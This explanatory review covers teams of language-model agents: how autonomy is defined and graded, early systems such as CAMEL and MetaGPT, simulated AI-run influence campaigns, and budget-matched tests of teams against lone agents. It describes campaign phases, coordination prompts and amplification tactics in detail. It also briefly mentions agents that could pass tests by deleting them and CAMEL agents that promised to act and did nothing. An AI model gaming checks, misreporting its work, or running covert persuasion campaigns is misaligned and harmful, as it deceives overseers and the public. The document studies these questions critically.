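# Teams of language-model agents working toward an assigned goal with little human instruction: what has been demonstrated

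## What it means for a team of language-model agents to act on its own

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. A team is several such agents that share a goal or a workspace and can pass information to one another. Since 2023 researchers and companies have assigned such teams to write software, prove theorems and act as residents of simulated towns, and have often called the teams autonomous. They have used that word both when people planned every job and its timing beforehand and the agents only wrote the text, and when people supplied a goal and a test of success and the agents worked out the rest.

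### The loop and the software around it

Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents by their result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by their mechanism, as language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A mechanism is easier to check for. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by its mechanism alone, as a system that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. "Planning" here means only that the program produces text we would call a plan if a person had written it.

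A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so other software has to open files or send messages for it. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date. The software sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to open a certain file, and the software opens it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model then proposes a changed line. The software saves the change, runs the program, and sends the output, which is still wrong, back to the model. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

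That surrounding software is called the scaffold. Many writers call it the "harness" instead. Reid and colleagues use both words, one for the part that runs the loop and the other for added tools and memory. Besides relaying commands, the scaffold stores text and later adds it to the model's input. An agent "remembers" only through this text, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next.

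*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop as a chain of functions. At each step the agent receives an observation x and looks up relevant context c in its memory. A reasoning function turns these into an intermediate conclusion, r = R(x, c). A planning function then produces the next action or actions, u = P(g, r, c), where g is the goal. A tool carries out the chosen action and returns a result, and the agent stores the whole episode in memory before the next step. The loop uses g at every step but never produces it, so the goal has to come from outside the loop, though in a team it may come from another agent.

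### How agents connect

Reid and colleagues consider two agents a team once one can affect what the other does or knows. The agents may interact through direct messages, structured calls from one program to another, a folder of files that both can read and change, a database, or a forum where agents post and reply. They can be separate copies of one model with the same instructions, each with its own history.

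Whether one agent directs the others is separate from how the agents are connected, and teams with or without a leader can run on the same shared folder. Many teams have a lead agent (also called an "orchestrator" or "planner") that splits the goal into tasks and assigns them to helpers. Commercial coding tools worked this way in mid-2026, though the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely linked agents by design for anything other than coding. A lead agent can keep the overall plan consistent, but it can also become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole team can stop. In a leaderless team, each agent decides what to do from what it can see of the others. Qi and colleagues point out that this removes the single weak point but makes agreement harder to reach.

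The scaffold may direct a group of agents even when no agent leads it. If a script starts one agent at 9:20 and prompts it to answer another agent's message, the agents are not organizing themselves.

### What "no human involved" leaves open

During setup, people supply everything the agents start with: goal, instructions, roles, tools, data, tests and permissions. The agents then act during the run. An intervention is anything a person says to the agents or changes while they are running, and a checkpoint is a planned pause at which the system waits for a person to approve or correct something. "No human involved" usually means that the run had no interventions or checkpoints. People may still have made nearly every decision during setup, and they may have repaired the output afterwards.

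Seven questions bring out the difference.

1. Who set the goal and its measure? People usually supply both. An agent that picks its own measure of success may pick one it already meets.
2. Who split the work? A list of subtasks in the instructions settles this before the run begins. So, less visibly, does a folder with one empty file for each component.
3. Who assigned roles? A person may write "you are the tester", a lead agent may write it, or agents may drift into specialties.
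4. Who decided when each agent acts? It could be a timetable, a fixed order of turns, or the agents themselves responding to events.
5. Who checked the results? It may have been people, other agents or an automatic checker, meaning a program such as a test suite that reports whether work is correct without human judgment.
6. What did people say or do during the run? A single hint at the right moment can rescue a failing team, so a reader needs the log as well as the final product.
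7. What could the agents affect? Some work in a closed test environment. Others are part of a deployed system, one that people use for a real purpose, with real accounts, code or customers.

In one hypothetical run, someone creates ten agents to promote a brand of bicycle on a social network. This person writes ten personas, a list of talking points and a timetable in which the first agent posts at nine, the second replies at ten past, and so on every day for a week. Then the person goes on holiday. In a second hypothetical run, someone gives five agents a half-finished program, a suite of 300 tests of which 120 fail, a shared folder and a single instruction to make the tests pass. Then this person goes home for the night.

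| Question | Ten agents posting on a schedule | Five agents told to pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and measure | The person set the goal; nobody set a measure | The person set both, through the tests |
| Splitting the work | The person | The agents |
| Roles | The person, in ten personas | The agents, if they use roles at all |
| Timing | The timetable | The agents |
| Checking | Nobody | The test suite |
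| Human action during the run | None | None |
| What the agents can affect | A public network and its users | One copy of a program on a closed machine |

Neither run has a person in the loop, but the agents in the first decide almost nothing except wording. A single model that drafted the week's posts on Monday morning, combined with a timer, could replace all ten with little change in the result. No such replacement works for the second run. Which tests still fail at a given point depends on what the agents changed earlier, so nobody could have divided the work in advance. The agents have to handle conflicts when two of them edit the same file, abandon a repair that breaks something else, and choose what to try next. The second run shows more autonomy in the sense that the agents make more of the decisions that determine the outcome.

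This autonomy is still limited, because the person chose the goal and supplied the tests, and a good test suite in effect describes the finished program in detail. If the tests are sorted by component, they can also show how to divide the work. Small changes to the example would change this assessment. If the agents could edit the tests, they could "pass" by deleting them. If someone had messaged the team at midnight to leave one file alone, we couldn't tell whether the agents could have got out of trouble themselves. Autonomy is also not a measure of potential harm, since the agents with the least to decide are the ones that deal with the public.

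### Scales of autonomy

Attempts to grade autonomy long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organizations build for themselves, traces these attempts to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user. That paper illustrates all five levels with the same agent, the same tools and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

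At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work and can take over any task. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences, and the user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

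Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose, separate from capability (how well the agent performs). A weak agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision is therefore more autonomous than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. The distinction matters for teams because agents that are free to choose may choose badly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents built on models up to GPT-5 delegate 50 arithmetic questions to either of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agents often settled on the worse helper within a few rounds and stayed with it.

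Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when measuring them than when defining them. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a task with no help, then adding help level by level until it reaches a set score. They would grade its autonomy by the least help it needed. But a more capable model will need less help to reach the same score, so the grade will rise with capability even if the developers don't change when the agent must ask a person.

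The scale also fits single agents better than teams. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so a helper may take orders from a lead agent at level 1 while people only observe the team as a whole. And if the criterion is the user's role during the run, both invented runs belong at level 5, because the users are equally absent from the posting agents' run and the programming agents' run. The runs differ in how much the users wrote down beforehand, which the scale does not record.

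### The first systems, 2023

Four systems from 2023 set the pattern for much of the later work, and they differ considerably in how much of the teamwork their designers scripted.

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents, all running on the same version of ChatGPT, into a small simulated town resembling the computer game The Sims. The researchers wrote a paragraph describing each agent's occupation, relationships and habits, which the scaffold stored as the agent's first memories. The scaffold then logged everything each agent perceived. It chose which memories to show the model by scoring them on how recently the agent had used them, how important the model had rated them and how closely they matched the present situation. It also periodically prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent events, and stored those conclusions as memories.

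In the best-known result, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at a café from five to seven, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. They scripted none of the invitations. Over two simulated days, the number of agents who knew of the party rose from one to thirteen. Isabella invited guests and got Maria to help decorate, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Of the twelve agents invited, five turned up. When the researchers questioned the other seven, three said they had other plans, and four expressed interest but had not planned to attend.

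People wrote the characters and set the event, its time and its place, while the agents spread the news and decided whether to come. This was modest coordination, since the party had no work to divide beyond some decorating and no measure of success beyond attendance. Park and colleagues also suspected that the model's training had made the agents too cooperative, which would inflate the results of any test of whether they get along. In their controlled experiment, 100 people ranked versions of the system by how believable individual agents' answers to interview questions were, so the evidence for group behavior comes only from the two-day simulation.

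*CAMEL*, published by Li, Hammoud and colleagues in 2023, moved from social life to assigned tasks. A person supplies an idea, such as a program for trading shares, and names two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. One model call makes the idea more specific. Two agents then talk. The "user" agent gives one instruction at a time and the "assistant" agent carries it out, until the user agent outputs a fixed marker meaning that the task is done. Qi and colleagues class this as distributed coordination, but the prompts specify which agent gives the orders and include the command "Never flip roles!"

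In some CAMEL conversations, the assistant agent began instructing the user agent, which obeyed. In others, the assistant repeated the user agent's instructions, or promised to act and did nothing, or the two agents kept thanking each other and saying goodbye. The scaffold stopped a conversation when the roles reversed, after three rounds without an instruction, or at 40 messages. Li and colleagues compared CAMEL's answers on 100 general tasks with the same underlying model's single-attempt answers. Human judges preferred CAMEL's answer 76% of the time and the single-attempt answer 10% of the time; the rest were draws.

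That margin is large, but the comparison favored the pair. The two agents had many turns while the single model had one, and GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed their conversation into the answer the judges read. The experiment therefore does not show whether two agents do better than one agent given the same number of steps and the same help from GPT-4. A model also generated the roles and tasks from prompts the researchers had written, so the researchers set the goals only indirectly.

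*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) used a much longer script, modeled on a software company with five roles. In a fixed order, the product manager turned a request into a requirements document, the architect turned that into a design, the project manager distributed the tasks, the engineer wrote code and the quality tester wrote tests. Agents published their documents to a shared pool and subscribed to the kinds their roles needed. Each agent started work only once its required inputs had arrived. The engineer could run its code against tests and retry up to three times.

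On seven software tasks, Hong and colleagues rated MetaGPT's programs 3.75 on average, on a scale where 1 means the code does not work and 4 means it is flawless. People still had to correct the code by hand, on average 0.83 times per program. Hong and colleagues also tested the system with some roles removed, on two tasks. The engineer agent alone scored 1.0 and needed ten corrections. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5. Two tasks are a very small sample, but if the effect is real, it is evidence that a division of labor borrowed from human companies helped these models. The test does not show whether the agents could have found a useful division themselves, because their roles were assigned in advance.

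ChatDev, which Chen Qian and colleagues released the same year, also simulated a software company. Qi and colleagues describe it as a pipeline of predefined roles running through planning, coding and testing, so here too the designers had divided the work. Its agents coordinated mainly through dialogue, whereas MetaGPT's exchanged documents. In a comparison by Hong and colleagues, who built the rival MetaGPT, ChatDev scored 2.25 for working code and needed 2.5 corrections per program. In the same comparison, ChatDev's programs averaged 78 lines and MetaGPT's 251, far less than agent teams wrote in the 2026 runs on Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced computer-checked mathematics.

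Qi and colleagues class the roles in Generative Agents, CAMEL and MetaGPT as static, meaning fixed before the run. Later systems began to leave that decision to the agents. AutoAgents lets agents choose collaborators from a pool to suit the task, and AgentVerse can form new teams during the work. Many such systems still rely on rules of thumb to judge when another specialist would help and when it would only add noise. Designers who wrote those rules still decided part of the division of labor in advance.

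## Simulated influence campaigns

An influence campaign is an organized attempt to shift public opinion, often through accounts that conceal who runs them. Real campaigns already use AI, but researchers can't responsibly test a team of agents on the public, so they put the agents on a simulated social network instead. Some of the strongest claims that agent teams can work without people are based on two of these simulations. In both, nobody intervened once a run had started. How much was left for the agents to decide is a separate question, and for one of the studies the answer depends on the wording of a prompt in an appendix.

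### Ten campaign agents and forty simulated users

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues at the University of Southern California and two other universities simulated a small version of the social network X. All 50 accounts ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign accounts, prompted to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that no other account had seen. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles derived from real Twitter accounts that had posted about the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned toward the campaign's message and half against it.

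Each run lasted 50 rounds. In each round, the software showed every agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. The agent could then post, comment, re-share, like, follow or stay silent. With only 50 accounts in the network, the feed probably held most of what anyone had recently written. Unlike a campaign on a real platform, this one hardly had to compete for attention.

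The researchers tested the campaign agents under different conditions. In the shared-goal condition, each agent was given the goal but no list of teammates. In the named-teammates condition, the prompt also listed the agent's nine teammates. The strategy-meeting condition added a pause every five rounds, during which the agents read summaries of how their posts had performed and each made three recommendations. A separate agent, which never posted, counted the recommendations and sent the five most common back to the group. Orlando and colleagues call this voting, although the agents did not vote on each other's recommendations.

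Each condition ran three times, with these average results:

| Measure | Shared goal | Named teammates | Strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of ties among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of campaign agents' original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in which posts campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
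| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the number of ties that exist divided by the number that could exist. Each of the ten agents can re-share or comment on posts by the nine others, and a tie from A to B is separate from a tie from B to A, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible ties. When the agents had only a common goal, they formed about 67 of these (a density of 0.74), which left room for only about 23 more. Telling them who their teammates were added about 13, bringing the total to about 80 (0.89).

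Ten agents with 50 rounds to interact will come close to the maximum density under almost any conditions, which may hide differences between the conditions, as Orlando and colleagues acknowledge. The conference version, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reports ten runs of each condition, with much the same outcome (densities of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87). The researchers also built a network of 500 accounts, including 100 campaign agents with 9,900 possible ties among them. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting in any of 300 rounds, or about a dozen turns. Density was 0.028 with a shared goal (about 280 ties), 0.044 with named teammates (about 440) and 0.048 with strategy meetings (about 480). These densities are far below the maximum, and naming teammates in the prompt raised density by more than half. This is better evidence that the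 prompt changed the agents' behavior, though the researchers appear to have run the larger network only once per condition.

The re-sharing figures show the same early jump. If a campaign agent had chosen evenly among the other 49 accounts, 18% of its re-shares would have gone to teammates. The actual figure was 82%, even before any agent had a list of teammates. All ten agents were writing about one candidate under one hashtag, so an agent looking for posts that served its goal would mostly find those by the other nine. We wouldn't usually call this coordination if supporters of a football club were re-sharing one another's posts.

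The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and then compares the lists. Campaign agents scored about 0.9 and ordinary users about 0.62, so sharing a goal made a large difference. Changing the condition had almost no effect, and the increase from 0.89 to 0.90 is statistically significant only because the test treated every pair of posts as a separate observation, although all the posts came from a handful of runs. The overlap measure compares which posts two agents re-shared over a whole run. Orlando and colleagues describe higher overlap as more "synchronized" amplification, but the measure doesn't account for when the agents acted.

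The hashtag figures, which seem to show that the campaign influenced its audience, are the weakest of the set. They appear to cover every original post in the network, including the campaign's own. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the accounts, so if all accounts posted equally often and the campaign always used its hashtag, the figure would reach 0.20 even if no ordinary user adopted it. Some ordinary users did adopt the hashtag, but the shared-goal average of 0.42 has a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs, far larger than the increase to 0.47. The conference version also gives exactly the same hashtag figures, including the standard deviations, while most other results changed slightly when the number of runs went from three to ten. The hashtag figures may therefore be left over from the original three runs.

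Other signs of audience response are mixed. Users re-shared campaign posts more often in the better-informed conditions, but they commented at the same rate in every condition, about once for every three posts. The audience did not become more varied. The conditions also did not differ significantly in how soon users adopted the hashtag after first contact, or in how many times users had to see it before adopting it.

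### What "without human guidance" leaves standing

Orlando and colleagues write that none of the conditions gave the agents "explicit coordination guidelines". However, the appendix to the conference version prints the prompts, and the named-teammates prompt does instruct the agent to coordinate with the listed accounts. It also includes the words "Coordination is not optional" and tells the agent to keep considering how it can support what its teammates are doing.

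The condition therefore changed both what the agents knew and what they were ordered to do. No group received the names without the order, so the experiment can't support the study's best-known finding, that "simply revealing" who shares a goal produces nearly as much coordination as open discussion. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* shows how to separate such effects. Groups of agents played a guessing game without talking to each other, and the researchers randomly assigned them to have no personas, personas only, or personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the instruction.

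Even the shared-goal prompt gives the agents more than a goal. It describes each one as an operator in an orchestrated campaign, which implies that the agent has colleagues. The prompt for the strategy meetings also steered the agents, by asking them to focus on consistent messages, audience engagement and collaboration. They settled on five strategies, which Orlando and colleagues liken to those of real influence operations: boosting successful posts, keeping the message consistent, engaging receptive users, promoting one another, and using shared phrases. The prompt accounts for all of these except boosting successful posts, which agents would naturally propose after reading a summary of which posts succeeded.

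A second difficulty is that the preprint is inconsistent about how actions were chosen. According to the main text, the agents chose them autonomously, but according to the appendix, a random number generator with a threshold of 0.5 selected the actions and the model produced the content. The procedure in the appendix differs from that of the software the group started from. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) let the model itself choose between posting, re-sharing and staying inactive, and stressed that no probabilistic rule was involved.

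If the appendix is right, a random draw determined how often an agent re-shared, so that frequency is not evidence of strategy. One agent said it wanted to re-share a post because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates". That may explain why it chose that post, but the decision to re-share anything at all may have come from the draw. The comparison between conditions is less affected. The draw presumably worked the same way in all three, so the rise in re-shares going to teammates must come from the agents' choice of whom to re-share, which the model made.

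No person wrote a post or picked a target during the runs. Ten agents with a common goal ended up closely linked and repeating each other, and agents that were given their teammates' names and told to cooperate favored their teammates even more. Adding meetings made little further difference, at least on the measures of who interacted with whom. This comparison is fairly clean because the agents in both conditions had the same instruction to cooperate. Because of that instruction, the results don't show that agents began to coordinate merely because they learned who their teammates were. They do show that agents can follow an instruction to cooperate over 50 rounds without reminders from a person, which is a real ability but a more ordinary one than coordinating without being told to.

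The public accounts claimed more than the study showed. The university's press release, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), opens with an imagined election in which agents flood real platforms "without a single human being in the loop", and mentions only much further down that the study was a simulation. The Washington Times (2026) correctly reported that a person must set the goal and assemble the team, but also reported that the agents cooperated without explicit instructions to do so. The mistake is understandable, because the same claim appears in the preprint's discussion of the results.

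Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "even simple AI agents" can coordinate in this way and that such campaigns could soon be "much harder to detect". The group's results with smaller models are evidence against the first claim, because those agents often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. The study included no detector, but its campaign agents overlapped in what they re-shared about three times as much as ordinary users did, and the overlap grew as they coordinated more. Platforms can look for this kind of pattern, as the researchers recommend in the release.

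### IO Factory: a thousand operators and a manager

The USC study had no run without a campaign, and only the counting agent directed its other agents. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to information operations, included a manager agent and a comparison without a campaign. Its main experiments put 1,000 campaign agents, called operators, among 10,000 simulated users. The manager read summaries of the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance, but could not post. All the agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

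A campaign had ten phases. The operators first studied the population (reconnaissance), drafted possible messages (narrative design) and set up their accounts (infrastructure). Campaign material became public only in the fourth phase (content production). Operators then relayed it through other accounts (laundering), brought it into ordinary conversations (integration) and repeated it widely (amplification). Next, they stepped back while the software recorded any effect (absorption). The manager then reviewed progress (adaptation), and the run ended with evaluation.

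A program called the run controller sat between the agents and the simulated platform. Decisions divided up as follows:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which attitudes to shift, and in which direction | People, before the run |
| The order of the phases and the actions allowed in each | People, before the run |
| When to move to the next phase | The run controller, using preset conditions and time limits |
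| Which agents got a turn | The run controller |
| What the campaign's messages should be | The model, working from the target that people had set |
| What guidance to give the operators | The manager agent |
| Which of the allowed actions to take, and what to write | Each operator |
| Whether a proposed action went ahead | The run controller |

On its turn, an operator saw only part of the platform and proposed one action. If the action needed text, the model wrote it in a second call. The controller then checked the proposal against the operator's permissions, the current phase, what the operator could see and the rules of the experiment, and blocked it if it failed any of these checks.

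These agents had more to decide than the ten in the USC study. They devised the messages, and the manager could change its guidance as results came in. After the adaptation phase, a campaign could return to an earlier phase, up to a preset number of times. But the phases themselves formed a campaign plan, which the designers had based on published descriptions of how human-run operations proceed. An operator couldn't skip the reconnaissance or start posting early.

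### How the simulated attitudes moved

Each simulated user held a number from 0 to 10 for each attitude under study, such as trust in public institutions. The software changed the number by a formula. When a user encountered a post, a language model acting as judge rated the post's relevance, its direction, its persuasiveness and its own confidence in the reading. The change in the user's attitude was then

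Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is the judged persuasiveness, τ the user's trust in the source, u a weight for that user, r a weight that falls when the same user meets the same post again, λ a rate set for that attitude, d the direction of the post, and γ the judge's confidence. Suppose, with invented values, that p is 0.6, τ is 0.5, u and r are 1, λ is 0.1, d is +1 and γ is 0.8. The attitude rises by 0.024, say from 5 to 5.024. If a second encounter with the post halves r, it adds 0.012. The software cuts off any result below 0 or above 10.

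Olejnik and colleagues measured the campaign's effect by pairing each campaign run with a baseline run that had the same users, platform and formula but no operators or manager. They subtracted the change in average attitude during the baseline run from the change during the campaign run. They call the difference "directional lift" and count it as positive when the attitude moved in the campaign's intended direction.

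One campaign sought to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia. Over 13 matched pairs, the lift was 0.132 for support for eating insects and 0.130 for trust in Russia. A separate campaign to lower trust in public institutions achieved 0.336. All three results were statistically significant, and they equal 1.3% to 3.4% of the range on a ten-point scale. There was one campaign account for every ten users. In the first campaign, the software processed about 495,000 encounters per attitude, or about 50 per user, and about a third of them changed anything. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of encounters did.

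The formula nearly guarantees the direction of these results. If the weights and ratings are never negative, only d determines whether an attitude goes up or down, so a user who distrusts the source moves less but never in the opposite direction. Once a thousand operators publish posts that the judge considers relevant and on message, and users see them, the average has to shift toward the campaign's target. The experiment could still have failed if the agents had wandered off topic or reached nobody, so the result does show that they could stay on task through a long campaign. The size of the shift depends on settings the researchers chose, such as λ.

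The baseline also limits what the experiment can show about teamwork, because it removes a thousand accounts, all their posts and the manager at once. A comparison with, for example, a thousand accounts that publish prewritten messages on a timer would show whether the agents' decisions mattered, and running the same operators without the manager would show whether it mattered. The results include neither comparison, and the USC group did not test a scripted campaign either. Both studies therefore leave open whether a team of agents runs an influence campaign better than a single model that writes all the posts in one session.

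A simulated user's attitude score could evidently rise without any matching change in what that user posted about, which suggests that the scores were only loosely tied to behavior. By the end of the campaign on public institutions, about 43% of the users' own posts concerned that subject. In the other campaign, about 3% concerned Russia and 1% concerned eating insects, even though those two attitudes had moved by the same amount. The researchers did not track topics in the baseline runs, so the 43% can't be credited to the campaign.

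Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". Olejnik, the lead author, takes a different tone in the blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, writing that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". Olejnik does acknowledge there that everything happened on a simulated platform and that people specified the targets, directions and boundaries beforehand. Given those conditions, "autonomous" fairly describes what happened between the start and end of a run. Olejnik also describes larger runs, with up to 100,000 simulated users, as giving results consistent with the smaller ones. In the paper, the run of 100,000 users and 10,000 operators is used only to show that the system works at that size, and the claims about attitudes are based on the smaller matched runs.

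### Why a simulated audience is not the public

To be persuaded by a post, a person has to see it, take it in and change their mind. IO Factory simulates the first step and computes the other two. The USC study measures only what its simulated users posted and re-shared, not their opinions. The preprint reports that more than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after exposure to ten campaign posts. RaftLabs' *AI can now run propaganda without human direction*, a company blog post, describes this exposure as enough "to convert most of the sympathetic audience". But those users were twenty copies of Llama per run, with profiles that already agreed with the campaign, and Orlando and colleagues warn that using a hashtag does not imply endorsing its message.

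Simulated users could still be informative if they responded to posts roughly as people do, but evidence that they do is thin across the field. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent human societies. Many relied solely on someone's judgment that the agents seemed believable. Even the most rigorous did not adequately establish operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. For example, a simulation accurate enough to test whether software can handle 10,000 accounts may be far too inaccurate to predict an election.

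OASIS, one of two systems in that review that bear directly on the influence studies, is the simulated platform on which IO Factory runs. Its developers had tested whether an early like or dislike on a comment leads others to react the same way, as it does on Reddit. The agents followed the early reaction more strongly than people do. If simulated users in general follow others this readily, simulations will exaggerate the effect of any campaign that works by making a message look popular. This concern applies more to the USC study, where the users' own choices spread the hashtag, than to IO Factory's attitude scores, which come from the formula.

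The other system is the one by Ferraro and colleagues that the USC group built on. They compared their simulated users with the real Twitter accounts behind them, and found that the agents discussed the same main topics and kept their political leanings. They also compared how often agents and real users used various keywords, and took a statistically significant result from a Mann–Whitney test as confirmation that the two matched. A significant result on that test ordinarily means that two sets of numbers differ, so this check seems to be evidence against a match. Their agents also ran on a much smaller model than the USC agents, so even a successful check would not automatically apply to the USC system. And an agent that stays in character may not change its mind as the real user would have.

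Studying how people change their minds requires human participants. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 171 participants talked with a language model by text or voice, and the views of those it tried to persuade shifted more than those of a control group. Language models can therefore persuade people, at least in conversations they have agreed to have. The study doesn't show how the same people would react to a stranger's post while scrolling, or to forty strangers who seem to agree.

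Some researchers use human data to make the simulated audience more realistic. *PersuaRealSim simulation data and trained models* (2026) describes a persuasion judge trained on 46,846 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and say so when it happens. The judge's ratings are therefore partly tied to recorded changes of mind, unlike those of IO Factory's judge. However, the people on that forum came looking for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most.

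A stricter check would be to show the same messages to real and simulated people and compare the effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines how researchers validate simulated participants, lists a study that did this with pandemic messages by correlating simulated effects with real ones. Individual differences also matter, because a campaign's success may depend on the unusual minority who are easy to sway or eager to pass messages on. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated samples fail to match the full variation of a human population.

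Orlando and colleagues intend to calibrate their campaign agents with data from verified operations, and Olejnik and colleagues want to compare their judge's ratings with those of human readers. Data from past operations would make the campaign agents more realistic, but it mostly shows what the accounts posted and who interacted with them, and seldom what anyone came to believe.

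## Controlled comparisons of agent teams with agents working alone

The influence studies left open whether a team does better than the same agents working separately. More agents make more attempts, which raises the chance of success even if no agent reads another's work. A fair test of teamwork has to separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of extra attempts.

### Best of k

The simplest alternative to a team is to have k agents attempt the same task separately and keep the best of their k results. Researchers call this best of k. If one agent succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

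1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each agent's chance of success, p, is 2%. If four agents work independently, they all fail about 92.2% of the time (0.98⁴), so at least one succeeds about 7.8% of the time. With sixteen agents, at least one succeeds about 27.6% of the time, even though the agents don't communicate and none has become better at the task.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts fail independently, and that something can identify a successful attempt. An automatic checker can do this, but many tasks have none. Copies of one model may also fail for the same reason, in which case their attempts aren't independent. Finally, p has to be the success rate on the task in question, because an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. If agents have a 20% chance of solving one of ten tasks and no chance of solving the other nine, their average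 success rate is 2%. Sixteen attempts at each task raise that average only to 9.7%, because more attempts can't help where p is zero.

Even so, copies of one model can get very different results. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs of one model started from the same point on the same task, and their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. Much more compute did not close the gaps. Each run tended to settle in an "idea basin", a cluster of similar solutions. Keeping the best of eight runs is clearly worthwhile here, and communication between agents might work even better if a stuck agent could learn of a better basin from the others.

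### What counts as an equal budget

A team of five should not get five times the resources of the single agent it is compared with. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) sets the rule that a team must be compared with the best single-agent system that has the same total resources, including those used for communication. Resources are usually measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes. A message of m tokens uses about 2m tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If five agents each send a 200-token note to the other four, the team writes 1,000 tokens and reads 4,000.

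Researchers disagree about which resource to equalize when comparing teams with single agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) equalized the tokens agents wrote, including hidden reasoning. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so equalizing all tokens would mostly have penalized teams for giving each member its own copy of the instructions. Other studies equalize steps, running time or money, and the choice can change whether a team beats a single agent.

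Debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, has performed poorly in tests with equal budgets. *PACE* (2026) reviews several such tests. In one, Ferreira and colleagues made 5,500 runs with 23 models, and debate often matched or did worse than a majority vote among separate answers. In another, Nguyen and colleagues found that sampling separate answers did at least as well as debate in 93% of settings. Tran and Kiela, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), held thinking tokens equal on questions that require linking several facts, and single agents again did better. In debates of this kind, the agents usually have little information besides one another's opinions.

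### A shared folder against separate attempts

The strongest evidence that communication helps comes from tasks where agents can test their ideas. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared directory, with no lead agent and no assigned roles. (This is a different Park from the one who worked on the simulated town.) The agents wrote findings and scores to a common log and claimed numbered slots so that no two began with the same approach. The researchers prompted them to publish evidence, to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better, and even then to keep some variation of their own. People supplied rules for cooperating, while the agents decided what to try and when to switch approaches.

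The main test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public grid-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves under 1% of the games alone. The researchers chose a weaker model to leave room for improvement, since newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily. They ran 64 single-agent trials per game, and 20 trials per game for each team size. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, against 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, against 2.2% for the best of five. It took 13 separate agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. The headline claim that a team performs as well as about four times as many agents working alone is based on these results.

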